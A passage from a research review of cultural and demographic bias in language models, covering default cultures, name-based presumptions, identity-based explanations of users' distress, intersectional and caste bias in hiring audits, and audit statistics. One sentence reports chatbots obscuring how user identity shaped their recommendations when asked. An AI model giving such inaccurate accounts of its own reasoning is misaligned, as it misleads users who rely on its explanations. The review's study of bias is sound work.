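None of these criticisms fully accounts for the largest gaps. GPT-4 scored 83% on questions about the United States and 26% on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic, a difference of 57 points. Asking about Ethiopia in English narrows the gap by 20 points, which suggests that the model's weak Amharic causes about a third of it. The remaining 37 points are twice the scoring error found for Persian, so most of the remaining gap probably reflects missing knowledge of how people in Ethiopia live.

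A test can also show that a model has improved, as long as the questions are new and the scoring stays the same. It can reveal mistakes that a developer can fix, such as describing South Korea when asked about North Korea. A high score is harder to interpret because it may come from easy answer options or leaked questions, and because a model can know a convention without using it, as *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) argues.

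Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers aim for localization, which means making a product work for a particular group of users, instead of trying to make a model understand culture in general. This makes the test easier to design. For example, a company that offers a meal planner to schools in South Korea can ask the people who run the cafeterias whether the schools would serve the meals it suggests, without needing a score for the model's knowledge of Korean culture.

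## What culture does a model assume when it writes?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What are some dinner options I can try?" without saying where they live or what they normally eat. The model might suggest spaghetti, tacos and roast chicken, which is little help to a user in Dhaka. These suggestions come from a default culture, the one a model's output reflects when the prompt gives no sign of the user's own. If the model instead finds the name Daisuke in the user's account, it might infer his culture from the name and suggest grilled mackerel with miso soup, even though this Daisuke grew up in Ohio and has never cooked Japanese food.

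A model can wrongly apply its default culture to a user, or wrongly infer the user's culture from their name. There is good evidence that models do both, although the default is less consistently Western than researchers often suggest. A model can make either mistake even if it does well on tests of cultural facts. Correcting one can also make the other worse, because a model that ignores names falls back on its default, and a model that adapts to them more readily will misjudge more people.

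### Western dishes in Arabic sentences

An early and influential test of models' default culture used Arabic. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected about 20,000 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities and similar items. They also took 628 sentences from Twitter and blanked out one such item in each. In 250 of them, the context was clearly Arab, such as a boast about the writer's Arab cooking. The rest had neutral contexts.

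For each sentence, the researchers paired Arab items with Western ones and checked which of the two the model thought more likely to fill the blank:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{pairs in which the Western item is more probable}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In a clearly Arab context, the score should be close to 0, but the models averaged between about 40 and 60, roughly the same as in the neutral sentences. Even models trained only on Arabic did badly.

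A score of 50 means no preference either way, so the result is better evidence that the models ignored the context than that they preferred Western items, as Naous and colleagues describe it. Ignoring the context is still a serious failure, because a model that favors neither Arab nor Western dishes in a sentence about Arab cooking will often pick the wrong one. The right score for the neutral sentences is harder to determine, since, as the researchers point out, an Arabic speaker living abroad may prefer the local culture.

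The training text is probably part of the cause. When the researchers built simple word-counting models from six Arabic collections, the model built from Arabic Wikipedia had the highest Western score, mostly because many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects. The models built from local news and tweets had the lowest scores.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since many of the 16 models were small programs designed to fill in missing words. But the study also found models making the opposite mistake. When asked in Arabic for a story about a named character, they used words such as "poor" more often if the name was Arab, and many of the stories about characters with Arab names began by saying the character was born into a poor and modest family.

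### Which advice do models prefer?

A cultural default can also show up in advice. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas about family, work, education and other subjects. Each dilemma came with ten possible answers, one for each group of societies in GLOBE, a large research project on cultural values. The answers were unlabeled, and the model had to choose one and explain why.

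If the models chose evenly among the groups, each group's answer would get 10% of the choices. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, between 16.1% and 30.6% of the time and 20.2% on average. The Germanic answer followed with 12.4%, then the Sub-Saharan African (11.5%) and the Anglo (11.3%). The Middle Eastern and North African answer got 5.8% and the Eastern European one 5.6%. The researchers rotated the order of the options and found that position had a negligible effect.

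It is less certain what the models preferred. OpenAI's o3 model wrote all ten answers from descriptions of each group's values, so the "Nordic" answer is o3's idea of egalitarian, consensus-seeking advice. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its own group, but the researchers didn't ask people to choose between them. If people in Cairo and Warsaw also tended to pick the consensus-seeking answer, the result would be weak evidence of the models' culture. Rahman and Salam call the models' outlook "Westerncentric", which fits the Western lean that Tao and colleagues found in OpenAI's models. The label fits less well with another result, in which the Sub-Saharan African answer finished slightly ahead of the Anglo one.

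### What happens to the people writing?

Neither study shows that a default affects anyone. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each person wrote three short texts in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and a fourth asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose who would get GPT-4o's suggestions, which appeared in grey after the cursor, as in Gmail.

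GPT-4o's most common suggestions were pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. In an average task, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. GPT-4o wrote about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% of the text in the Americans' essays.

The researchers then compared the essays as vectors and read them for cultural references. They conclude that the suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. The change affected style as well as content, and some participants described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. Because the researchers assigned the suggestions at random, this is the best evidence that a model's default can change what people write. The evidence comes from 36 Indians who had suggestions and 24 who didn't, all recruited through an online platform whose Indian users may already know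 American culture unusually well.

The claim that Americans gained more from the tool is weaker. Suggestions cut average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but the savings didn't differ significantly. Americans gained more speed per accepted suggestion only in an analysis restricted to essays with seven or fewer accepted suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit suggestions in more tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but their significance test treated 100 resamples of the same data as 100 separate observations. The resamples varied enough that a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance.

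In a preliminary check, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text before the cursor had an Indian context, which suggests a partial fix. A writer who has typed only "My favorite food is" gets pizza, but might get a different suggestion after mentioning Chennai. The default therefore has the most influence at the start of a text, when the writer may still be deciding what to say.

### Is the default Western?

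The culture a model assumes depends on the question. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, asked models for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions, including the dinner question above. When the prompt included no name, the models mentioned Japanese and Indian things more often than those of any other country.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* found that models usually declined to guess a user's country when given no clues. When they did guess, the most common answer was the United States. The largest Qwen model, from China, guessed it 94% of the time. The same models gave prices in dollars but preferred metric units, which Americans don't normally use.

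These results are compatible. A model may mention sushi and curry because English-language writing presents them as interesting options, and use Celsius because most of the world does. The scoring method also affects the results. Most readers of English see ramen as a cultural suggestion but don't see a sandwich that way, so counting recognizably national dishes probably underestimates an American default.

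### Reading a culture into a name

Pawar and colleagues chose 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries, half men's and half women's, using data on Facebook users. They put a line such as "My name is Daisuke" in the system prompt, then asked one of more than 80 questions. Some questions asked directly about tradition, such as which traditional outfit to wear to a wedding, while others, such as one about dinner, didn't. The main experiment used four open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, which produced about 360,000 answers, all in English.

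A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then judged whether each answer favored a given country. An answer counted as a presumption if its first suggestion named that country's culture, but not if it named another culture. If the first suggestion was generic, the judge looked for repeated references further down. Greetings that implied the user came from the country could also count.

A Japanese suggestion to someone named Daisuke isn't necessarily due to the name, because the models also suggest Japanese food to people who give no name. The researchers therefore subtracted the default. For country $c$,

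$$\text{presumption}_c = P(\text{answer favors } c \mid \text{name from } c) - P(\text{answer favors } c \mid \text{no name})$$

South Korean and Russian names had some of the largest effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised the share of answers favoring those countries by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and in two models they made suggestions from those countries slightly less common than when no name was given. A smaller test of GPT-4o-mini found strong presumptions for Japanese, Korean, Indian and Turkish names.

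Most individual names triggered few presumptions. The paper lists the names that triggered the most for 25 of the countries, but not for South Korea or Russia. Daisuke had the highest count, with 133 answers that favored Japan, about a third of all answers for that name. Pooja had 115 for India and Giuseppe had 84 for Italy. The top Canadian name, Nicole, had only 8, and the top Portuguese name, Margarida, had 9. These counts include the default, which inflates the Japanese and Indian numbers.

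The effect is larger here than in the study by Weeber and colleagues, where a name in the system prompt hardly ever changed a model's advice. That study compared groups by age, gender and race on subjects such as health and law. A question about food or festivals gives a model much more opportunity to use a name, and Daisuke indicates a country more clearly than most American names indicate a race.

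Presumptions about culture were disproportionately common when a question contained the word "tradition". These are the easiest to defend, since someone who asks for a traditional wedding outfit presumably has a tradition in mind, and their name is the only clue to which one. They are harder to defend when someone just asks for dinner ideas.

The measurement is also rougher than it looks. The judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 300 answers, but most answers contain no presumption, so a judge that labeled every answer presumption-free would also have scored well. A second method, which checked the answers against a database of cultural facts, correlated only weakly with the first (0.22 across countries, models and topics). The two methods agreed much better on the countries with the strongest effects, so those findings are fairly reliable, but the ranking of the countries in the middle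 is not.

### Names that several countries share

Many names belong to more than one country. The table shows how often the answers to some of these names favored each country.

| Name | Share of answers favoring each country |
|---|---|
| Juan | Mexico 13.9%, United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| Mark | United States 10.1%, United Kingdom 5.6%, Ireland 3.0%, Canada 1.0% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
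| Yu | Japan 15.2%, China 13.7% |
| Fabio | Italy 14.6%, Switzerland 1.1% |

Pawar and colleagues call this flattening because the models connect a name mainly with one dominant country. A Peruvian named Juan would get Mexican suggestions almost five times as often as Peruvian ones.

Some of these results are reasonable given the countries' populations. Mexico has about four times as many people as Peru, and the United States has more than eight times as many as Canada, so the ratios for Juan and Mark roughly match the population ratios. Population doesn't explain the results for the other names. China has more than ten times as many people as Japan, yet Yu got slightly more Japanese suggestions. Egypt has the most people of the four countries listed for Ali but ranks last. For these names, the suggestions seem to reflect how prominent each country's culture is in the models' training text.

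The American figure for Juan is about as high as Mark's, so it may reflect the models' default more than the name.

### Explaining someone's distress by their identity

This kind of presumption is much more serious when a person asks for emotional support than when they ask for a recipe. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used about 1,300 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom had expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. None of the posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, disability or immigration status. The researchers signalled identity with a stated label rather than a name. They added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of each post, left the rest unchanged, and gave the posts to six models.

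Models recognized a risk of suicide and provided crisis contacts at nearly the same rates whichever identity the writer stated, but the stated identity changed how some models explained the distress. In one case, a writer was worried about rent. The model's reply mentioned "financial worries" when the writer was White, but replaced that phrase with "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant.

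In the main set of posts expressing suicidal thoughts, the models attributed the writer's distress to their identity in 1.9% of replies when that identity was marginalized and 0.2% when it was a majority one. In posts about loneliness without suicidal content, the rates were 5.8% and 0.3%. Immigrants fared worst, with Gemini 3.8 Flash attributing their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies on one dataset and 34% on another. They were also among the least likely to be given a support service for people in their situation.

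When the researchers replaced "I'm an immigrant" with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", models attributed distress to these at most 1.4% of the time. This partly answers the objection that the models were only responding to a detail people rarely mention for no reason. Some of the difference may still reflect a reasonable guess, because being an immigrant is a likelier source of hardship than being a teacher. But the writer had given a different reason, the rent. A reply could treat the rent as the problem and ask whether immigration has anything to do with it.

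The true rates may be higher than reported. Another model, GPT-5 nano, labeled the replies. One of the researchers confirmed 24 of 25 flagged replies and found nothing to flag in 25 unflagged ones. That sample of unflagged replies is too small to rule out a miss rate of several percent, which would be large next to the overall rate of 1.9%.

When the researchers replaced the general instructions with guidelines written with a clinician, the attributions fell to 0.3% on one dataset and 0.8% on the other. The models also mentioned the writer's identity less in general, so some people may have lost support that was relevant to them.

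### Knowing where a user is from and using it

The models described so far adapted too readily, but models can also fail to adapt when the evidence is good and the right answer is uncontroversial. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested this with measurement units, which a country's residents mostly agree on. Its dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 conversations covering ten countries. In a typical conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac, shows the chatbot a picture of it and asks for the temperature. The reply should be in Celsius for this user and in Fahrenheit for an American.

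The best models in each family named the user's country about 80% of the time with one clue of this kind, and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, even though they had instructions to tailor the answer to the user's background. Llama 3.2 often got the units wrong even when the user stated their country.

The researchers then told the models to work out the user's background before answering. This closed most or all of the gap for the strongest models, so they must have had both pieces of knowledge and had failed to combine them. Smaller models improved less.

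A fairly high unit score doesn't show that a model used the clue, because most of the ten countries use the metric system. A program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time. The improvement after the extra instruction is stronger evidence, because the conversations were the same.

Health advice is harder because people from the same culture want different things. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 invented people from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds. Each person follows some of their culture's norms, such as deferring to elders about treatment, and avoids others. They reveal these preferences over 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot, without naming their culture. The model being tested then answers 52 real health questions for each person, and GPT-5.2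 checks each reply against a list of what that person would want.

These are the shares of items on the list that two of the models satisfied, separately for norms the person follows and norms the person avoids:

| What the model had | GPT-5.2, follows | GPT-5.2, avoids | Gemini 2.5 Pro, follows | Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
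| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| The person's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

The high "avoids" scores seem to come mostly from ordinary advice that never mentions elders, though Varadarajan and colleagues describe them as resistance to stereotypes. In the first row, GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% without knowing anything about the person, and reading 18 conversations added only about four points. For someone who does want the family involved, ordinary advice almost always falls short.

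The low absolute numbers are less informative. Even when the norms were stated outright, GPT-5.2 satisfied only about a fifth of the "follows" items, so the lists may contain more than a sensible reply to a medical question would include. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and the lists and graded the replies, and its grades matched those of two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time. The contrast between the columns is large enough to hold up despite considerable grading error, but small differences between models probably would not.

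### When is adapting a service, and when is it a stereotype?

Hardly anyone would object if a model gave a French user the temperature in Celsius, but many people would if it attributed the user's distress to being an immigrant. Both responses apply a generalization about a group to one person, so generalizing alone doesn't make a response a stereotype.

Two things that do differ are how much members of the group vary and how much a wrong guess costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the presumption fits this user, $b$ the benefit if it does, and $c$ the harm if it doesn't. Adapting helps on average when $pb > (1-p)c$, which is the same as

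$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

Using Celsius for a user in France is easy to justify, because nearly everyone there uses it and a wrong guess only means the user has to convert a number. If a wrong cultural explanation of someone's distress does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the explanation needs to be more than 90% likely to be right, and a single word about the person's background can't justify that much confidence. Suggesting dinner based on a user's name falls between these two cases. Most people named Daisuke live in Japan, but one who writes in English from an American address may well not want Japanese food, and may already know more about it than the model could tell him.

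This calculation doesn't account for who bears the errors. A guess that is right for most people named Juan is wrong for a Peruvian Juan every time he asks. Average accuracy is a weak justification for guessing when the errors always fall on the same minority, and it is irrelevant if the model could ask the user instead.

Consent also matters. Someone who writes "I'm Korean, what should I cook for my parents?" has offered that information for use, unlike someone whose name happens to be in the account. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that several popular chatbots produced racially stereotypical recommendations for four American racial groups, whether users had revealed their identity deliberately or only through indirect cues. The same restaurant tip can be what one user wanted and an insult to another, and the researchers note that bias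 is often hard to tell from personalization in practice.

The strongest argument for adapting to a user's culture is that a model that doesn't adapt still assumes one, as when Indian participants got suggestions about pizza and Christmas. A rule against using any cue would protect Daisuke in Ohio from a wrong guess but wouldn't help the user in Dhaka. This argument supports using what users reveal, but it is weaker support for guessing from a name, because a model can also offer a wider range of suggestions or ask what the user likes to cook.

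Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should say when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. Pawar and colleagues want chatbots to disclose assumptions based on names too, so that users can correct them. Developers could also use disclosure to test whether an assumption is appropriate. It's acceptable to tell a user "I've used Celsius because you seem to be in France", but "I've suggested miso soup because your name is Daisuke" would embarrass most companies, which is a good sign that the model shouldn't be doing it. Disclosure can't rely on the model's own account, though, because the replies in Kantharuban and colleagues' study obscured the influence of identity when users asked about their recommendations.

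Even a user who wants an answer from a particular culture may get a caricature. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 questions about problems with partners, relatives, friends and colleagues. The models answered either in one of twelve languages or in English in the role of a native speaker of that language. The researchers then had the native-language answers translated into English.

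The role-played answers used more words about togetherness and more positive language, but gave less concrete advice and addressed the other person's feelings less. When the models had to choose an action, role-play also made them more likely to recommend confrontation. For a woman whose boyfriend always says "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 wrote a gentle explanation in Korean, but something close to an ultimatum when it answered in English as a Korean. Won and Hu didn't compare either version with advice from Koreans, so it's unclear which is closer to what Koreans would say. At least one must be a poor guide, and an instruction to answer as a native speaker is the easier one for a developer to add.

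## What does testing one axis at a time miss?

Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications, and equal numbers of people from four groups apply. The model approves these shares:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| White | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 55% |

An auditor who compares Black with White applicants finds no gap, and neither does an auditor who compares men with women. Yet a Black man is ten points less likely to get the loan than a White man. This is an intersectional effect, a difference for a combination of groups that the separate averages for each axis (here race and gender) don't show. One way to measure it is to subtract the racial gap among men from the racial gap among women:

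$$I = (60 - 50) - (50 - 60) = 20 \text{ points}$$

If race made the same difference for men as for women, $I$ would be zero.

The differences cancel exactly in the averages only because the groups are the same size. If 70% of the Black applicants were women, the Black average would rise to 57%. The auditor would then report a small advantage for Black applicants, though Black men would be no better off.

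The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in a 1989 article on American discrimination law. In one case she discusses, Black women sued General Motors over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so its Black women employees had little seniority and lost their jobs first. The court saw no sex discrimination, because the company had hired White women earlier. The court also wouldn't let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim.

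### Race and gender in résumé scores

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found a real example of partial cancellation. (They are a different team from An, Acquaye and colleagues, who studied acceptance emails.) They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the work history, education and skills at random from real-world data. They then gave each résumé a random name and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100. These are the differences from White men's scores, in points:

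| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.074 points below White candidates, a gap that is not significant at the usual 5% level. But $I$ is 0.459 points, about six times the race gap and as large as the gap between women and men.

Differences of this size can still change who gets hired. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would get a job. Compared with similar White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

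The version published in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to the researchers' summary for VoxDev, all five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men below White men. Developers have since replaced all five, so the result may not hold for current models.

Race and gender also interact in other audits, but not always in the same way. Black women often did best in the study of acceptance emails but usually fared worst in GPT-4's advice on prices and elections. In Wilson and Caliskan's résumé rankings, women's names had the advantage only 11% of the time and Black men's names never beat White men's, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). The White names in that test were much more common than the Black ones. Together, these audits are fairly good evidence that averaging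 over gender can hide racial gaps, but they don't give a reliable rule for which group does worst.

The choice of names can also create an apparent intersectional effect. If the Black men's names on a list suggest poverty more strongly than the Black women's names do, a reaction to class will look like a racial penalty that falls only on men. Adding gender to an audit doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from relying on one kind of cue, not from testing one axis.

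Even comparing average scores for every combination of race and gender can miss differences in how much qualifications count for each group. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found little average discrimination against minority groups, but signs of a candidate's productivity counted for more in some demographic groups than in others. Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment similarly rewarded a stronger résumé more under a White name. An auditor has to vary the qualifications as well as the names to detect this.

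### What a broad category hides

A single axis can also be too coarse. *Name of Thrones* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini only students' full names. The model predicted each student's school maths score and suggested an hourly wage for a research assistantship. The table gives the results for boys and how much girls' results differed from theirs.

| Names | Boys' maths score | Girls' difference | Boys' hourly pay | Girls' difference |
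|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | +0.9 | $20.40 | −$0.30 |
| Indian | 85.6 | +1.4 | $20.10 | −$0.50 |
| White | 84.7 | +2.0 | $20.10 | −$0.20 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | +1.9 | $18.50 | −$0.30 |
| Thai | 79.2 | +0.6 | $17.90 | −$0.10 |

Boys in the three Asian groups average 84.2, half a point below White boys. An audit with a single "Asian" category would therefore show the two groups as nearly equal, even though Chinese boys scored 3.1 points above White boys and Thai boys 5.5 points below. It could also show an Asian advantage or disadvantage, depending on which countries' names its designers picked.

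The effect of gender also varied by group. A girl's name raised the model's estimate of a student's chances of becoming a chief executive for White and Hispanic students and lowered it for Chinese and Indian students.

The low ranking of Thai names is less certain than it looks. The same paper has a second set of results, for White first names paired with other surnames, that also includes scores for the original groups. In that set, Thai boys scored 80.8, only 0.4 points below White boys at 81.2, though Chinese boys were still clearly ahead at 86.1. The prompts also gave as little context as the ones that produced GPT-4's bicycle offers, whereas a teacher would normally have a student's work to go on.

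*Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026), by the same researchers, tested whether such rankings hold in other languages. It used 45,000 names from nine groups: Black, Chinese, Hispanic, Indian, Iranian, Jewish, Russian, Thai and White. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 predicted each person's score in a maths competition and rated how "authentic" the person was. The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai, and the Chinese and Thai prompts gave the names either in Latin letters or in the script of the prompt. The five combinations of language and script produced 900,000 responses in total.

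The researchers compared the order of the nine groups using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. DeepSeek's maths rankings hardly changed, with every correlation at 0.90 or above. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second, with White, Hispanic and Black names at the bottom.

GPT-4o-mini's maths rankings depended on the script used for the names. The rankings for names in Latin letters correlated at about 0.94 with each other, but at only 0.66 with the rankings for names in Chinese or Thai script. In Thai prompts, Chinese names fell from first place to sixth when the researchers wrote them in Thai script. Authenticity ratings changed even more, with Thai names ranked last in English and first in Thai.

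Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo say that changing the script can produce "inversely correlated" rankings. That can't be true of the maths rankings in general, since their average correlation of 0.66 means the two orders largely agree. The script may also affect how well the model recognizes a group rather than how it judges that group. Either way, an audit in English with Latin letters is a poor guide to how GPT-4o-mini would treat students at a school in Bangkok.

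### Groups missing from an American list

Most audits in this field use a few racial categories from the United States. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who used four, acknowledge that this is a simplification. *Small Changes, Big Impact* instead used Singapore's census categories and found that résumés with Malay or Indian associations tended to rank lowest. An audit with American categories couldn't have found this, because those categories group people of Chinese, Malay and Indian descent together as Asian.

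American lists omit caste, a hereditary social position that has long influenced whom people in India marry and what work they do. Brahmins are at the top of the traditional hierarchy, and Dalits, whom others long treated as untouchable, are at the bottom. An audit that compared Indian names with White names would average the results across all caste groups.

*Sima AIunty* (2026) varied caste and income in marriage profiles and had five models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, evaluate possible matches. The models rated matches within a caste highest, and ratings fell as the distance between the two castes grew. At equal distance, the models generally favored the higher-caste candidate and gave Dalit candidates an additional penalty.

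Comparing average ratings for each caste would miss part of this bias, because the bias depends on which castes are paired. Some of it may reflect what a model expects families to accept, since many Indian families prefer a match within their caste. The extra penalty for Dalits is harder to explain that way, because it is in addition to the effect of distance between castes.

Models also underrepresent lower castes in what they write. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write stories about weddings and other events in several Indian states, then compared the characters' castes with the population's. They used the official category of General castes, which covers groups outside India's affirmative-action lists for disadvantaged castes and tribes. The General-caste share of characters exceeded the share of the population by 57 percentage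 points in Uttar Pradesh, the largest gap, and by 23 points in Tamil Nadu, the smallest. Asking for more diversity removed the imbalance only sometimes.

They describe this bias as "winner-takes-all" and think it is stronger than the imbalance in the training text, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The claim is plausible because a model that always picks the likeliest continuation could write about upper-caste families in nearly every wedding story, even if only 60% of wedding stories on the web involved them.

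The evidence on caste bias in hiring decisions is mixed. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) reports five studies of caste and occupation in which, according to Roy and colleagues, models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. Roy and colleagues also cite DECASTE (Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2025), which documented caste stereotypes in models' output. However, Rao and colleagues (2025) found no significant effect when they changed the names in Indian interview transcripts, and Roy and colleagues found little or no caste bias when they tested four models with complete résumés.

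The evidence of caste bias is stronger for stories, stereotypes and matchmaking than for hiring. As with race, names may matter less once a model has detailed information about a person, or the model may not associate the names with a particular group.

An Indian audit would also need to test axes other than caste. *IndiCASA* (G S and colleagues, 2025) used 2,575 human-checked sentences to test several open-weight models on caste, gender, religion, disability and socioeconomic status. Disability bias was especially persistent, while religious bias was generally lower, perhaps because developers worldwide have tried to reduce it.

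### Rich countries and poor ones

A comparison of Black and White Americans also leaves out nationality. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, 2026) collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models in English, Chinese and Russian. They inserted the names of countries, politicians and companies into about 1,000 sentences per task and had the models classify each sentence. In one sentence, a country presents an ambitious plan, but partners check its claims about funding and find them unsupported. The correct label is "not credible", whichever country the sentence names.

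For each sentence, they turned the model's probabilities for the possible labels into a score $s$, which is higher when the model leans toward favorable labels. They then compared a country's score with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for all countries in the same sentence:

$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Sweden averaged +0.62 across four tasks and Denmark +0.60, while Syria averaged −0.91 and North Korea −1.26. Western industrialized countries averaged +0.277 and countries in the Global South −0.053, and richer countries generally scored higher than poorer ones. Prompts in Chinese and Russian produced biases in the same direction as English prompts, but less than half as large.

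The number of data points makes this pattern precise, but doesn't show that it is large in practice. The formula measures differences relative to how much results vary between countries, so a tiny difference can produce a large score. Suppose a model gives a sentence a 2% chance of being labeled "credible", with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points between countries. A score of +0.62 would then mean a change of 0.06 percentage points, which would almost never affect the label.

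Elbouanani and colleagues concede that some differences may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness, but these differences are still unjustified because each sentence contains enough evidence to determine its label. However, the study tested countries, politicians and companies, so it doesn't establish that a Syrian job applicant would do worse than a Swedish one.

Opposite biases can cancel out in an average over tasks, as they do in an average over gender. Israel scored +0.149 on average in three tasks and −0.427 in the fourth, which was about breaches of international law. Its average over all four is therefore about 0.005, which looks neutral.

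### Stereotypes about invented groups

Even a long list of groups would miss biases that a model develops as it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The model plays a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). In each of 40 rounds, it sees a job and picks one of four applicants, one from each village. It then learns whether that person did well, and earns a point if they did.

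In the main version of the hiring game in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. The models still came to prefer people from particular villages for particular kinds of work, more strongly than human players did. If a Tufa succeeded as a lawyer, the model tended to choose a Tufa for similar jobs and learned little about the other villages. Newer and larger models generally sorted people more rigidly, and OpenAI's o3 was the most rigid of the 15 models.

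In this version, the habit didn't hurt the mayor's results, since every choice was equally good. Wu and colleagues ran another version in which each village was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the best village for each type. They were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so they had formed preferences without learning the real differences. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

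The effect is probably weaker when a model knows more about each person. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding people's age and education made most models' choices less dependent on ethnic group. Lower success rates also helped, because failures gave the models a reason to try other groups. Most instructions to be fair had a limited effect, but a bonus for variety worked well for nearly every model except Gemini. If the model had already hired $n$ people from a village for that type of job, the bonus for hiring another was $1/(1+n)$.

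A standard name audit can't detect this kind of bias, because each prompt starts afresh, with no record of how earlier hires turned out. Averaging over many complete games could hide it too. If early luck leads the model to favor Tufa for legal jobs in one game and Reku in the next, every village may get an equal share of those jobs overall, even though each game was heavily segregated. An auditor therefore has to measure the sorting within each game. The problem applies mainly to systems that use a record of their past decisions to make new ones.

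### What each extra axis costs

Researchers have good reasons not to test every combination of axes. Five axes with two groups each make 32 combinations, and comparing every pair takes 496 tests. Even if the model treated everyone alike, about 25 of those tests would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance.

Gaps that arise by chance would also look large, so an auditor who checks enough small groups will nearly always find one that seems badly treated. Suppose 3,200 people apply and each has a 50% chance of approval. With 100 people in each of 32 groups, the highest and lowest approval rates would typically differ by about 20 percentage points. If the auditor split the same people into two groups, the typical gap would be about 1.4 points.

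Intersectional effects also take more data to detect than ordinary gaps. With $N$ applicants split evenly into four groups, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group, the standard errors are

$$SE_{\text{race gap}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad SE_{I} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of $I$ is twice that of the race gap, so detecting an intersectional effect takes four times as many applicants as detecting a race gap of the same size. If approval rates are near 50%, an audit needs about 18,000 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.1-point race gap, and about 71,000 for an intersectional effect of the same size. Detecting an intersectional effect half that size would take four times as many applicants as that.

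A single-axis test may also be the right one for the question. VoxDev's article notes that anti-discrimination rules often treat race and gender as separate categories. If a regulator wants to know whether a system disadvantages Black applicants as a whole, one precise estimate is more useful than 32 noisy ones. This is a weaker reason to ignore combinations altogether, because courts don't always separate race and gender. In 1980, an American appeals court accepted that a Black woman could claim discrimination as a Black woman.

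### Getting enough data

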